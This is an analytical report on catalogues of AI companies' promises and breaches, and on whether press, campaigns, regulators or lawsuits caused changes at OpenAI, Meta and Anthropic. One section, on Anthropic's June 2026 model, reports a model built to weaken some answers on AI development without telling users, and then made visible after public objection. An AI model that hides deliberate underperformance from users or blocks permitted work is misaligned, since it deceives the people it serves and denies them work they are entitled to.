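ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* uses a similar format with less documentation. It pairs "What They Say" with "What They Do", and ControlAI's *Projects* dates it to January 2025. The pairs on Anthropic and OpenAI have no dates, so a reader can't tell how long a company took to change course. Some pairs are not contradictions. One sets Anthropic's view that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority against its lobbying for fines only after a catastrophe. Someone could hold both positions if they believed the threat of fines works better than advance inspections. Another pair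 sets a promise not to advance the state of the art against the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic advertised as outperforming its competitors. This is much closer to a breach, but whether it is one depends on the exact words of the promise, which the entry only paraphrases.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and is better known for the site's scorecard. In May 2024 he announced a separate page of companies' commitments, which he intended to keep up to date, and asked readers to report any that were missing. The announcement also listed useful commitments that no company had made, which few other catalogues include. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

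### The texts themselves

Two other organisations collect company documents without grading them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the list linked to frameworks from twelve companies and named six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published none. It put IBM and Samsung in between, since IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. That makes twenty companies, which matches the sixteen original signatories and four later ones in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Because the list names the companies that published nothing, a researcher can use it to calculate what share complied. The Seoul Commitment Tracker allows this too, but it covers sixteen companies instead of twenty,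 so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

METR's *Published company policies* also records successive versions, including nine of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Five of the nine date from 2026. An analyst can use the old texts and the month of each change to check whether a company had adopted a policy before a campaign began. But the list includes no explanation of the changes. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in version 3.0, and the list does not mark that version as more important than the next.

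Open Terms Archive, a project that records online services' terms, dates changes much more precisely because its software checks the documents twice a day. Its *Generative AI Contrib* collection covered 141 documents from 48 services between 26 September 2023 and 1 December 2025. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started the collection to see how well AI services complied with draft laws, and volunteers later took it over. Open Terms Archive reports that a newer collection from the University of Bremen began on 11 November 2025 and covers 56 documents from 12 services. The two collections overlapped for about three weeks.

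Automatic collection has an advantage over a compiler's judgement because it keeps changes that no campaigner asked for and no journalist noticed, which are needed to estimate how often companies change their terms unprompted. The software sometimes loses track of documents, and the archive asks volunteers to help restore them. A larger drawback is that these documents mostly govern how people may use a product, so they would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's exit contracts or Google's arrangements with outside testers.

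### Lists of wins

Campaigners' own lists of achievements are a separate type of catalogue. PauseAI UK's review of its first year lists seven dated entries under "Track Record", from June 2025 to February 2026. They cover two conferences, an open letter, a book launch party, a film screening in Parliament, a parliamentary debate and a march. Six record things the group or its allies did. Only the entry on the open letter mentions a change at an AI company, Google's decision to give the UK's AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Such a list is good evidence for the early steps in a causal chain, such as who signed a letter and when, but much weaker evidence for the later ones.

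The list also omits the June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind. Google had not met most of the protesters' demands by the time it launched Gemini 3. The British chapter may not have regarded that protest as its own, but someone who relied on the review would count one campaign against Google, followed by one concession, when PauseAI's groups had mounted at least two campaigns.

The closest thing to a true catalogue of concessions covers only one company, OpenAI. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI when they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, published the status of each commitment in September 2026. It rated five as compliant,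 eight as presumed compliant, one as partially compliant, three as potentially noncompliant and one as uncertain. The other two were not yet due. Each entry cites the relevant paragraph of the agreement and explains the rating.

| Catalogue | Unit recorded | Period | Concessions or breaches | Dates | Stated cause | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | A policy change or alleged violation | Active in spring 2026 | Mostly breaches | Yes | Sometimes, for reversals | Sometimes |
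| Seoul Commitment Tracker | One company's grade | May 2024 to February 2025 | Both | A shared deadline | No | At the deadline |
| *The OpenAI Files* | A complaint with its sources | 2015 to June 2025 | Mostly breaches | Yes | Investors, for the restructuring | None after June 2025 |
| *Artificial Guarantees* | A statement paired with conduct | Up to January 2025 | Breaches | No | No | No |
| AI Lab Watch's commitments page | A promise | May 2024 to September 2025 | Promises | Unclear | Unclear | None after September 2025 |
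| METR's lists | A framework or a version of it | September 2023 to 2026 | Either | By month | No | Through new versions |
| Open Terms Archive | A version of a document | September 2023 onwards | Either | Within about half a day | No | Yes, while tracking works |
| PauseAI UK's review | An activity | June 2025 to February 2026 | One concession | By month | Only the order of events | No |
| Not For Private Gain | A commitment | October 2025 to September 2026 | Concessions | Agreement and deadlines | The attorneys general | Yes |

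### Causes and failed campaigns

The catalogues do record some causes, but mainly when a company does something the compilers dislike. *The OpenAI Files* blames investors for the restructuring, citing OpenAI's admission that investors had made their funding conditional on reforms. Gallagher attributes Anthropic's weaker policy to competition, citing statements from people at the company. An innocent reason for this imbalance is that companies often publish long explanations when they abandon a promise, because they expect criticism, and have much less need to explain a change that their critics wanted.

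Even Not For Private Gain, which names the attorneys general as the source of all 20 commitments, doesn't identify which ones OpenAI would have accepted anyway. One is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the company remains in San Francisco. Another is to keep the nonprofit's mission unchanged. Both could be valuable if OpenAI ever wants to move or rewrite the mission, but neither required it to change anything in 2025. The attorneys general therefore probably caused fewer than 20 concessions.

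None of the catalogues has a place for failed campaigns. In its first major campaign, The Midas Project called on Cognition in June 2024 to publish a safety policy based on testing its product, a coding agent called Devin, for dangers. The group chose a small start-up because campaigns against larger companies need more resources, and its founder wrote that the group didn't plan to stop until it had won. The Midas Project's home page later promoted its work on OpenAI and the Seoul signatories but did not mention Cognition, and METR's December 2025 list has no framework from the company. The campaign had probably not won its demand after eighteen months, although METR might have missed a policy from a company outside the Seoul group. Nobody recorded the result in one place, so an outsider has to infer it from three separate pages.

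Animal-welfare campaigners, whose methods the Midas Project adopted, have a much larger record of promises. In a discussion below the announcement of the Cognition campaign, the Midas Project's founder cited Chicken Watch, which reported 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, to show that campaigns can influence companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The figures do support that point, but they don't give a success rate, which would also require the number of companies that refused. The announcement acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far food companies would keep their promises.

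### How the gaps distort the picture

In a hypothetical case, campaigners make 20 demands and companies meet five, three of which they would have met anyway. A list of wins would include the five successes and omit the 15 failures. Companies met 25% of the demands with pressure and would have met 15% without it, so pressure accounts for two of the five changes, or 40%. Nobody could work this out from the list of wins alone, even if the campaigners had checked every entry carefully.

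Catalogues of breaches have the opposite bias. The home page of *The OpenAI Files* quotes Vox's account of the exit contracts but does not mention that OpenAI withdrew them within a week. It does acknowledge OpenAI's decision to keep its nonprofit in control, but argues that the nonprofit's board would lose much of its power. That argument may be right, but a reader who uses the catalogue to count what outsiders have won from OpenAI will get too low a figure, because it omits one concession and discounts another.

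Breach records are also biased against companies with detailed safety frameworks, since a company that has promised nothing cannot break a promise. In June 2024 the Midas Project complained that Cognition had said virtually nothing about safety. A catalogue of broken promises would have had no entry for Cognition, while Anthropic, which had promised more than most, would appear repeatedly. Researchers can therefore learn little from breach counts about which companies respond best to pressure.

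The compilers' other work also affects which events get an entry. The Midas Project's home page describes documenting a company's failings and then mobilising employees, customers and allies until the company adopts the safeguards the group wants. *The OpenAI Files* denies taking money or direction from Elon Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors, which answers a suspicion of commercial bias but not the worry that campaigners choose evidence that helps their campaign. METR doesn't campaign in this way, but it offers to help companies write the frameworks it lists, and it cautions that listing a document doesn't endorse it. This work doesn't make the individual entries false, but an analyst can't correct for the selection of events by checking the entries that exist.

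Almost everything in these records comes from public texts. Eight of the 20 commitments in Not For Private Gain's list are only "presumed compliant", which means the compilers saw no sign of a breach. One of the eight is a commitment to regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorneys general, but there is no public information about how often they meet or what they discuss. Concessions that a company makes privately, such as an agreement to give a regulator more time with a model, may never be catalogued. Researchers will therefore tend to overestimate how much of the effect of pressure consists of new documents.

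### A record fit for attribution

A better record would have one entry per demand, rather than per promise or breach. The compiler would open an entry when an identifiable group makes a specific public demand of a company, before anyone knows the outcome, so that failed campaigns are recorded too. The compiler would also note what comparable companies did when nobody pressed them, to show how often companies change without pressure.

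Each entry would need enough detail to test the explanations against each other. One example is a commitment OpenAI made to the attorneys general. The facts come from Not For Private Gain, but the rival explanations, the comparison and the counterfactual are judgements that another analyst might make differently.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Company and demand | OpenAI is to have at least one director, besides the chair of its safety committee, who sits only on the nonprofit's board |
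| Who asked, and when | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, in agreements of October 2025; earlier demands not recorded |
| Starting point | The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only director on the nonprofit's board alone |
| Response | Written agreement, with a deadline one year after the restructuring |
| Size | A changed text; no change in practice by September 2026 |
| Documents | Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum; paragraph 12 of the Delaware statement |
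| Stated cause | Part of the terms on which the attorneys general allowed the restructuring |
| Rival explanations to check | Musk's lawsuit; a plan OpenAI already had |
| Comparison companies | No close match |
| Likely course without the pressure | Probably no second director of this kind, since both directors appointed in July 2026 joined both boards |
| Status and date of check | Not yet met in September 2026; due in late October 2026 |
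| Compiler's interest | Campaigners who called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" |

The evidence on cause is stronger here than for most concessions, because the attorneys general had legal power over the restructuring and put the demand in writing. The entry can't show whether campaigners helped persuade the attorneys general to make that demand, which would need a second entry with the attorneys general as the target. The status also needs a date, because a researcher who used the September entry in December without checking again would miss whatever OpenAI did at the October deadline.

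Precise dates matter just as much at the start of an entry. *The OpenAI Files* dates Vox's passage on the exit contracts to 18 May 2024, a day after the article first appeared. One day makes little difference to most arguments, but OpenAI announced its change within a week, and an analyst trying to establish whether executives acted before or after a story needs the day and sometimes the hour. A compiler should save a copy of each page at the time, as Open Terms Archive does, because publishers may later update the dates.

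Such a record could become unmanageable, since people demand things of AI companies every day on social media. Requiring a named group, a specific change and a public date would exclude most of these demands. It would also help if two people, at least one of them uninvolved in the campaign, filled in the fields on cause separately and published their disagreements. Maintaining the record is harder, as the end of AI Lab Watch showed, but software can do much of the copying. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, which provides part of the explanation for those changes. A company's justification may be self-serving, but it has a date, and an analyst can compare it with what the company said before.

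## Changes made within days of public exposure

OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit agreements in May 2024 is the most precisely dated concession by any AI company. Reporters, executives and former employees published documents and statements within a week, so an analyst can order the events almost to the day.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for Vox that the ban on criticising OpenAI lasted for life, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Both people who refused to sign and people who signed and then spoke out could lose their vested equity. Business Insider noted that equity often makes up most of a tech employee's pay, so OpenAI was in effect threatening to take back past wages.

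The secrecy helped the terms to survive. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged in his leaked message that they dated from 2019, according to Hasnain. By May 2024 they bound hundreds of people, and many current employees had no idea, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Then Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, refused to sign, which left him free to talk. The rest happened quickly:

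- On Friday 17 May, Vox published Piper's story.
- On Saturday 18 May, Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that it was already changing its exit papers. Of the clause itself he wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have".
- On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published a second story with leaked documents, and executives took questions at the weekly staff meeting.
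- On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI sent its memo to former employees.

The leaked documents made the company look much worse. According to passages of Piper's second story quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign in two cases. One person declined and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and warned instead that it could prevent him from selling them, and shares of a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them.

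The memo's promise not to cancel vested shares applied whether or not the person had signed. OpenAI also released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a statement quoted by Quartz. A provision is mutual if the company also promises not to criticise the employee. The exception probably affected mainly senior people, who had the leverage to negotiate such terms. Bloomberg reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

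Outsiders could not easily check even that. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. The silence of the others is hard to interpret, because they might still be bound by the agreement and unable to say so, or free of it but unwilling to discuss a former employer. The post's title refers to a practice of some internet companies, which state on their websites that they have never received a secret demand for data and delete the statement if one arrives. Former employees could likewise post a dated statement that they are under no secret agreement, and readers could draw conclusions from who had not posted one.

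The promise about cancelling shares also did not limit OpenAI's control over share sales. By 23 May, the company had changed its text for future leavers and freed most past ones, but it could still use that control to put pressure on them less visibly.

### Whether Vox caused the change

The claim that Vox caused the change passes the hoop test on dates, because OpenAI was still sending out the old exit documents 18 days before Piper's first story. One of the documents she published, which contained the lifelong ban on criticism, was dated 29 April 2024 and signed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

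The same document weakens the main rival explanation, that OpenAI was already fixing the problem. Kwon's account puts the team's discovery around 20 April, but the document shows that OpenAI was still issuing the terms a week or more later. His account could still be true, since legal departments can be slow, but a company in a hurry to correct an embarrassing mistake could have stopped sending the letters. His account also doesn't explain why OpenAI released former employees from the terms, because noticing a bad clause in a form is no evidence of a plan to write to everyone who had signed it. Vox's reporting may only have sped up the new paperwork, but it very probably caused the release.

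The short gap between the Vox story and OpenAI's change is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because its weight depends on how close OpenAI already was to a fix. Suppose Vox had no influence. The clause was about five years old, and if OpenAI had been equally likely to drop it on any day in a period that long, the chance of its doing so within six days of the story would be about 1 in 300. If a fix was coming at some point in the next six months, the chance rises to about 1 in 30. Suppose also that a story that does force a change has a 50% chance of forcing it within six days. In the six-month case, the gap is then 15 times as likely if Vox caused the change, which would raise a starting probability of 25% to 83%. But if the new papers were going to be ready within a fortnight anyway, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the gap is almost no evidence of influence. A dated letter from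 April is therefore more useful to an analyst than the speed of the memo.

Staff anger was mostly an effect of the story. Bloomberg reported that employees raised concerns after reading about the agreements in Vox, and many could not have complained earlier because they had never heard of the terms. Their anger may still have been the main way the story led to the change. OpenAI paid its staff largely in shares, which are worth less to them if the company can cancel them. Executives may have feared resignations more than bad press. If so, the same story about a clause that employees didn't care about might have achieved nothing.

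OpenAI had other troubles that month. Bloomberg recounts that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the safety researcher Jan Leike had both just resigned, and that the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused the company of imitating her voice. The exit agreements did not cause these troubles, but the troubles probably made OpenAI more eager to end at least one dispute, so they should be counted as part of the cause along with the story.

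Legal risk is a weak alternative explanation because it doesn't account for the timing. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", but the clause had been just as unusual in 2019. Publication raised the legal risk by revealing the clause to lawyers and regulators for the first time, so any fear of lawsuits in May 2024 was largely another effect of the story.

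Altman's claim not to have known about the clause matters for understanding how exposure works. If he really didn't know, the story may have informed him, and a private email from a worried employee might have done the same. If he did know, publicity worked by making the clause too damaging to keep. His signature is on incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though chief executives don't read everything they sign. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in court in 2025 that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. Stronger evidence comes from the man who looked for a lawyer, because he objected in private and OpenAI responded with a new threat. This suggests that private complaints to the people who handled departures got nowhere, though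 it doesn't prove what Altman knew.

The case is good evidence for the power of journalism but much weaker evidence for that of campaigning, since no organised group played a visible part. Piper had documents about a practice that the company had hidden from its own staff, whereas campaigners usually object to practices that are already public. OpenAI also conceded little. It gave up a power that, by Altman's account, it had never used, and it didn't have to delay a product or share a model. The later campaign for AI companies, including OpenAI, to publish their whistleblowing policies is a more direct test of organised pressure.

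### Anthropic's hidden limits, June 2026

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

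*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, also objected, as did safety experts who usually side with the company. In a Fortune story dated 10 June, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) dates the public apology to 11 June, so the change took one or two days.

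Anthropic said it made the change because it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It had wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because users can probe it. The change satisfied people who objected to the concealment but not those who objected to the limits, because the restriction stayed. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice each time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals.

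Anthropic did have a plan to adjust its safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune on launch day that staff were working on improvements. But she was talking about harmless requests that the model wrongly blocked, and Anthropic warned that visible limits would wrongly block more of them for a while. A company trying to reduce such errors is very unlikely to have chosen a change that increased them, so the outcry is by far the best explanation. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier, which may have made it less willing to endure a long dispute with developers.

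The critics learned of the policy from Anthropic's own system card, not from a leak, so the company's openness about its safeguards made the pressure possible. If Anthropic had left the policy out of the card, users might have taken months to notice that a few answers in ten thousand were worse than they should have been.

### Meta's tagging feature, July 2026

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in a generated picture. The person was not notified and had to opt out to prevent it.

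The talent agency CAA asked for tighter protection the next day (Ray, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, 2026). SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told its members on 9 July to opt out and called anything short of a clear opt-in "unacceptable" (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). The consumer group Public Citizen also objected. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, said the company was getting a lot of feedback and considering its next steps (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). Meta removed the feature on the afternoon of 10 July, three days after the launch.

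In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta explained that it had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark". There is little reason to doubt this. Meta launched the feature on a Tuesday and removed it that Friday, so an existing plan to remove it is a much less likely explanation than it was for OpenAI's five-year-old clause. Wang's remark also shows that an executive was weighing the complaints before the decision. Meta's own lawyers may still have prompted the removal by warning about people's rights in their likeness, but they could have given the same warning before the launch.

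Dividing the credit among the objectors is much harder. The agency, the union, the consumer group and ordinary users all complained within three days, and complaints from any two of them might have been enough. Each can fairly claim to have contributed, but none can show that Meta would have kept the feature without its own complaint.

CAA and SAG-AFTRA had wanted the feature to be opt-in, but Meta went further and removed it. Meta kept the rest of the product, which included more than 30 new effects for Instagram Stories, image generation in WhatsApp and planned access for advertisers, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026). PPC Land also notes that Meta did not disclose how many pictures people had made with the feature or how many accounts they had used.

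### Meta's business terms, October and November 2026

Meta's next retreat took weeks and came in stages, which makes it easier to see what different kinds of pressure achieved. New terms for business accounts, due to take effect on 30 October, would have let Meta collect material from websites associated with those accounts and use it to "train" its products, among other things. In October, Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, reported that lawyers thought Meta could use the terms to justify scraping news sites for AI training. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied on 16 October that the aim was to get accurate information about products for sale.

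Meta first moved the date to 20 November. It then deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). On 28 October a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and two days later the UK's competition authority opened an investigation (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*). In the first days of November, Meta put the terms on hold indefinitely.

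The order of events fits the idea that press coverage won a delay and softer wording, and that legal action won the pause. It also fits a steady growth in publicity, to which the court case merely added. The Norwegian order can't fully explain the pause, because it dealt with a complaint by Norwegian companies and Meta paused the change everywhere. The British investigation made similar action in other countries more likely, and a company facing several such cases has good reason to stop before it loses the next one. Journalists' efforts alone don't readily explain the pause, because Meta was still planning to go ahead on 20 November after they had made their case.

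The news organisations reporting on the terms were also among the objectors, and the terms might have cost them money. This doesn't undermine the dates or the court order, but it is a reason for care with words such as "outcry", since these organisations helped create the outcry they described.

Meta said it paused the new terms to "take our time to get this right", as quoted by Tameez (2026) in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. The company has promised only a further update, so the new terms could return. Its existing terms remain in force, and it can still train AI models on the public posts of ordinary Facebook and Instagram users. The pause changed little if Stone was right that Meta never intended to scrape news sites, but it prevented a great deal, at least for now, if he was wrong.

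### OpenAI's data-centre pledges, November 2026

A shorter gap between outside pressure and a company's response is not always stronger evidence that the pressure caused it. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and communities across the United States voted to ban, pause or restrict new data centres. On 5 November OpenAI published a National Community Compact, a set of promises to the places where it builds data centres. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) presents the promises as a response to the election results.

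OpenAI promised to limit its use of nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to pay for the electricity and energy infrastructure that its future data centres need. It also promised more openness about construction and noise, a water plan suited to each community, and investment in services such as childcare and health care. On the same day it released a separate policy blueprint calling for new rules on data-centre developers.

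Hardly any large company could produce this compact in two days. Someone had to estimate what the electricity promise would cost, lawyers had to check the wording, and executives had to approve commitments that would apply to sites across the country. A draft almost certainly existed before any votes were counted, so the election result could have changed at most the release date, the tone and perhaps a few of the terms. Altman also posted on election night that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, but he could have written that post in five minutes.

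A simple check on any fast concession is to compare the time between the exposure and the concession with the time the work would have taken. Another is whether the company knew the date of the supposed trigger in advance. OpenAI could not have planned around Vox's story, but everyone knew the date of the election, and a company might well delay an announcement until the campaign was over.

| Change | Gap | Work required | Did the company know the trigger's date well in advance? |
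|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 6 days after the first Vox story | A memo and new exit papers | No |
| Anthropic's hidden limits | 1 or 2 days after launch | Extending a visible notice that other safeguards already used | It chose the launch date but probably did not expect the outcry |
| Meta's tagging feature | 3 days after launch | Switching off one feature | It chose the launch date but probably did not expect the outcry |
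| Meta's business terms | At least two weeks after Nieman Lab's report, and about a week after the court order | Postponing a document | No |
| OpenAI's data-centre pledges | 2 days after the elections | Costed promises and a policy blueprint | Yes |

Earlier local disputes explain the content of the pledges better than the election does. Writing a separate water plan for each town and no longer asking officials to sign secrecy agreements respond to residents and councils who have fought over particular sites, rather than to a national swing to the Democrats. Their opposition also predates the vote, because somebody had to draft the local measures and get them onto the ballot. OpenAI had plenty of warning, including from two of the winning candidates for governor, Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, who had called for a pause on data-centre development.

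The election may still have influenced the company before anyone voted, if executives in September expected a bad result and ordered a package to soften it. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need dated drafts or agreements for individual sites. If OpenAI had already accepted the same terms in several towns by the summer, the compact mostly restated at a national level concessions that local opponents had won. If the drafts began in the autumn and the electricity promise appeared only on 4 November, that promise should be credited to the election result.

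The pledges were also only promises when OpenAI made them. The electricity commitment covers future data centres that the company both owns and operates, which excludes existing sites and any that it rents. The pledge to "limit" secrecy agreements allows OpenAI to keep some of them. The blueprint's rules would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to propose them once it had decided to bear the costs itself.

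## Changes recorded by regulators

Outsiders had to use dates and leaked documents to work out why OpenAI changed its exit contracts. Regulators usually leave better evidence, because an official who can block a deal tends to put demands in writing and have the company sign them. The fullest record of this kind for an AI company concerns OpenAI's attempt to remove its business from its nonprofit's control.

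### The plan and the objections

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, but kept the nonprofit's board in charge and capped investors' returns. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure.

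Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags" within a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). But by then officials were already involved:

- On 9 October 2024, Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in response to news of the plan.
- In January 2025, The Markup (2025) reported that Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, had asked OpenAI how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit.
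- In February, a consortium led by Elon Musk's xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit.
- On 9 or 10 April, more than fifty organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion, as the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025) announced.
- Also in April, former OpenAI employees, scholars and civic leaders published Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which urged both attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's purpose.
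- On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The attorneys general mattered because a charity has no owners who could sue its board for giving away its assets, and American states leave most of that policing to their attorneys general. Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Either could have asked a court to stop the restructuring. The open letter pointed out that they would lose this power over OpenAI's business if the plan went ahead, which gave them their own reason to resist it.

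### Whether the letters moved the attorneys general

Neither April letter can have started the official inquiries. Jennings began hers six months earlier. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half, which would put its start in spring 2024, before OpenAI had published any plan. That length may be approximate, but Bonta's office was certainly asking questions by January 2025. The campaigner Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) therefore claims too much if its title refers to the April petition. Campaigners may have lobbied Bonta's office well before that petition, but the evidence would then have to come from 2024.

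The letters could still have made the two offices firmer. Suing one of the state's most valuable employers is much harder than asking it questions, and an official may find it easier with fifty civic groups in support. However, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists keeping the nonprofit in control among three aims that Jennings had pursued since her review began. If that is accurate, she already wanted the letters' main request before anyone sent them. But she published the list a year later, when it was natural to describe her aims as the ones she had achieved. A letter from her office to OpenAI dated before April 2025 would settle whether she already had this aim.

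Campaigners are more likely to have influenced the less obvious conditions. Any lawyer who enforces charity law would think of nonprofit control, but fewer would think of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 document in which the company promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". If campaigners raised the Charter in their correspondence before either office did, that would be much better evidence of influence than the fact that campaigners and the offices agreed on nonprofit control.

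The attorneys general would probably have pressed for nonprofit control without the letters. The letters may have made them press harder and shaped some of the detail, but the public evidence doesn't support the claim that OpenAI would have ended nonprofit control without the letters.

### Musk, the investors and the law

Musk's bid is the most serious rival explanation. Press reports in January 2025 put the shares that the nonprofit would receive at about $30 billion. A charity that gives up control of a business is supposed to get a fair price for it, and Musk's formal offer was more than three times the reported amount. Even if the offer was insincere, it made $30 billion hard to defend. If the nonprofit kept control, however, there would be no sale of control to price. OpenAI's lawyers made this argument to Bonta ten days after the May announcement, writing in OpenAI's *Response to Petition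 for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the bid would have "no relevance" even if it had been genuine, because control was not changing hands.

The bid also gave OpenAI's management a selfish reason to favor nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report of 17 February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. The structure OpenAI eventually adopted gives the nonprofit such rights through a special class of shares. OpenAI was therefore considering a form of nonprofit control seven weeks before the petition, which weakens the case that the letters won this concession. It weakens the case for the attorneys general much less, because they were already reviewing the plan in February and could have been part of the reason OpenAI was considering nonprofit control.

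Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the offer was a surprise because for-profit investors were trying to acquire a nonprofit, DW reported. His testimony confirms that the offer reached the board but doesn't establish that it changed the board's plans.

The timing is also consistent with the lawsuit having influenced OpenAI's decision. Only the week before OpenAI's announcement, a federal judge had dismissed some of Musk's claims and allowed others to go to trial, according to *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025). Keeping the nonprofit in control would have helped OpenAI to argue that it had not abandoned its mission. It didn't end the case, which went to a jury a year later. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury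 found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed. That decision left open whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust and then broken it, which Fortune (2026) had identified as a central issue in the trial. The verdict is little evidence of whether the lawsuit influenced the board, which was reacting to a risk in May 2025 without knowing how the case would end.

Musk and the attorneys general acted separately. In April 2025 Bonta's office refused Musk's application to sue on California's behalf. An analyst can therefore treat the official reviews as a separate source of pressure, though a lawsuit that keeps an issue in the news presumably makes it harder for officials to drop.

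Investors, by contrast, wanted OpenAI to change its nonprofit structure. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of that structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes in the near future. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, cites a report that SoftBank could cut its investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. Investor pressure helps explain why the attorneys general had so much influence, though it can't explain why OpenAI kept nonprofit control. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have dragged on past December and cost it $20 billion. The deadline and the attorneys general's legal power therefore acted as a joint cause, since each made the other more dangerous to OpenAI.

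The May plan still gave investors most of what they wanted. OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, and Altman told reporters that the new structure was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise". The plan satisfied both groups, so OpenAI seems to have given up less than the four-month dispute suggests.

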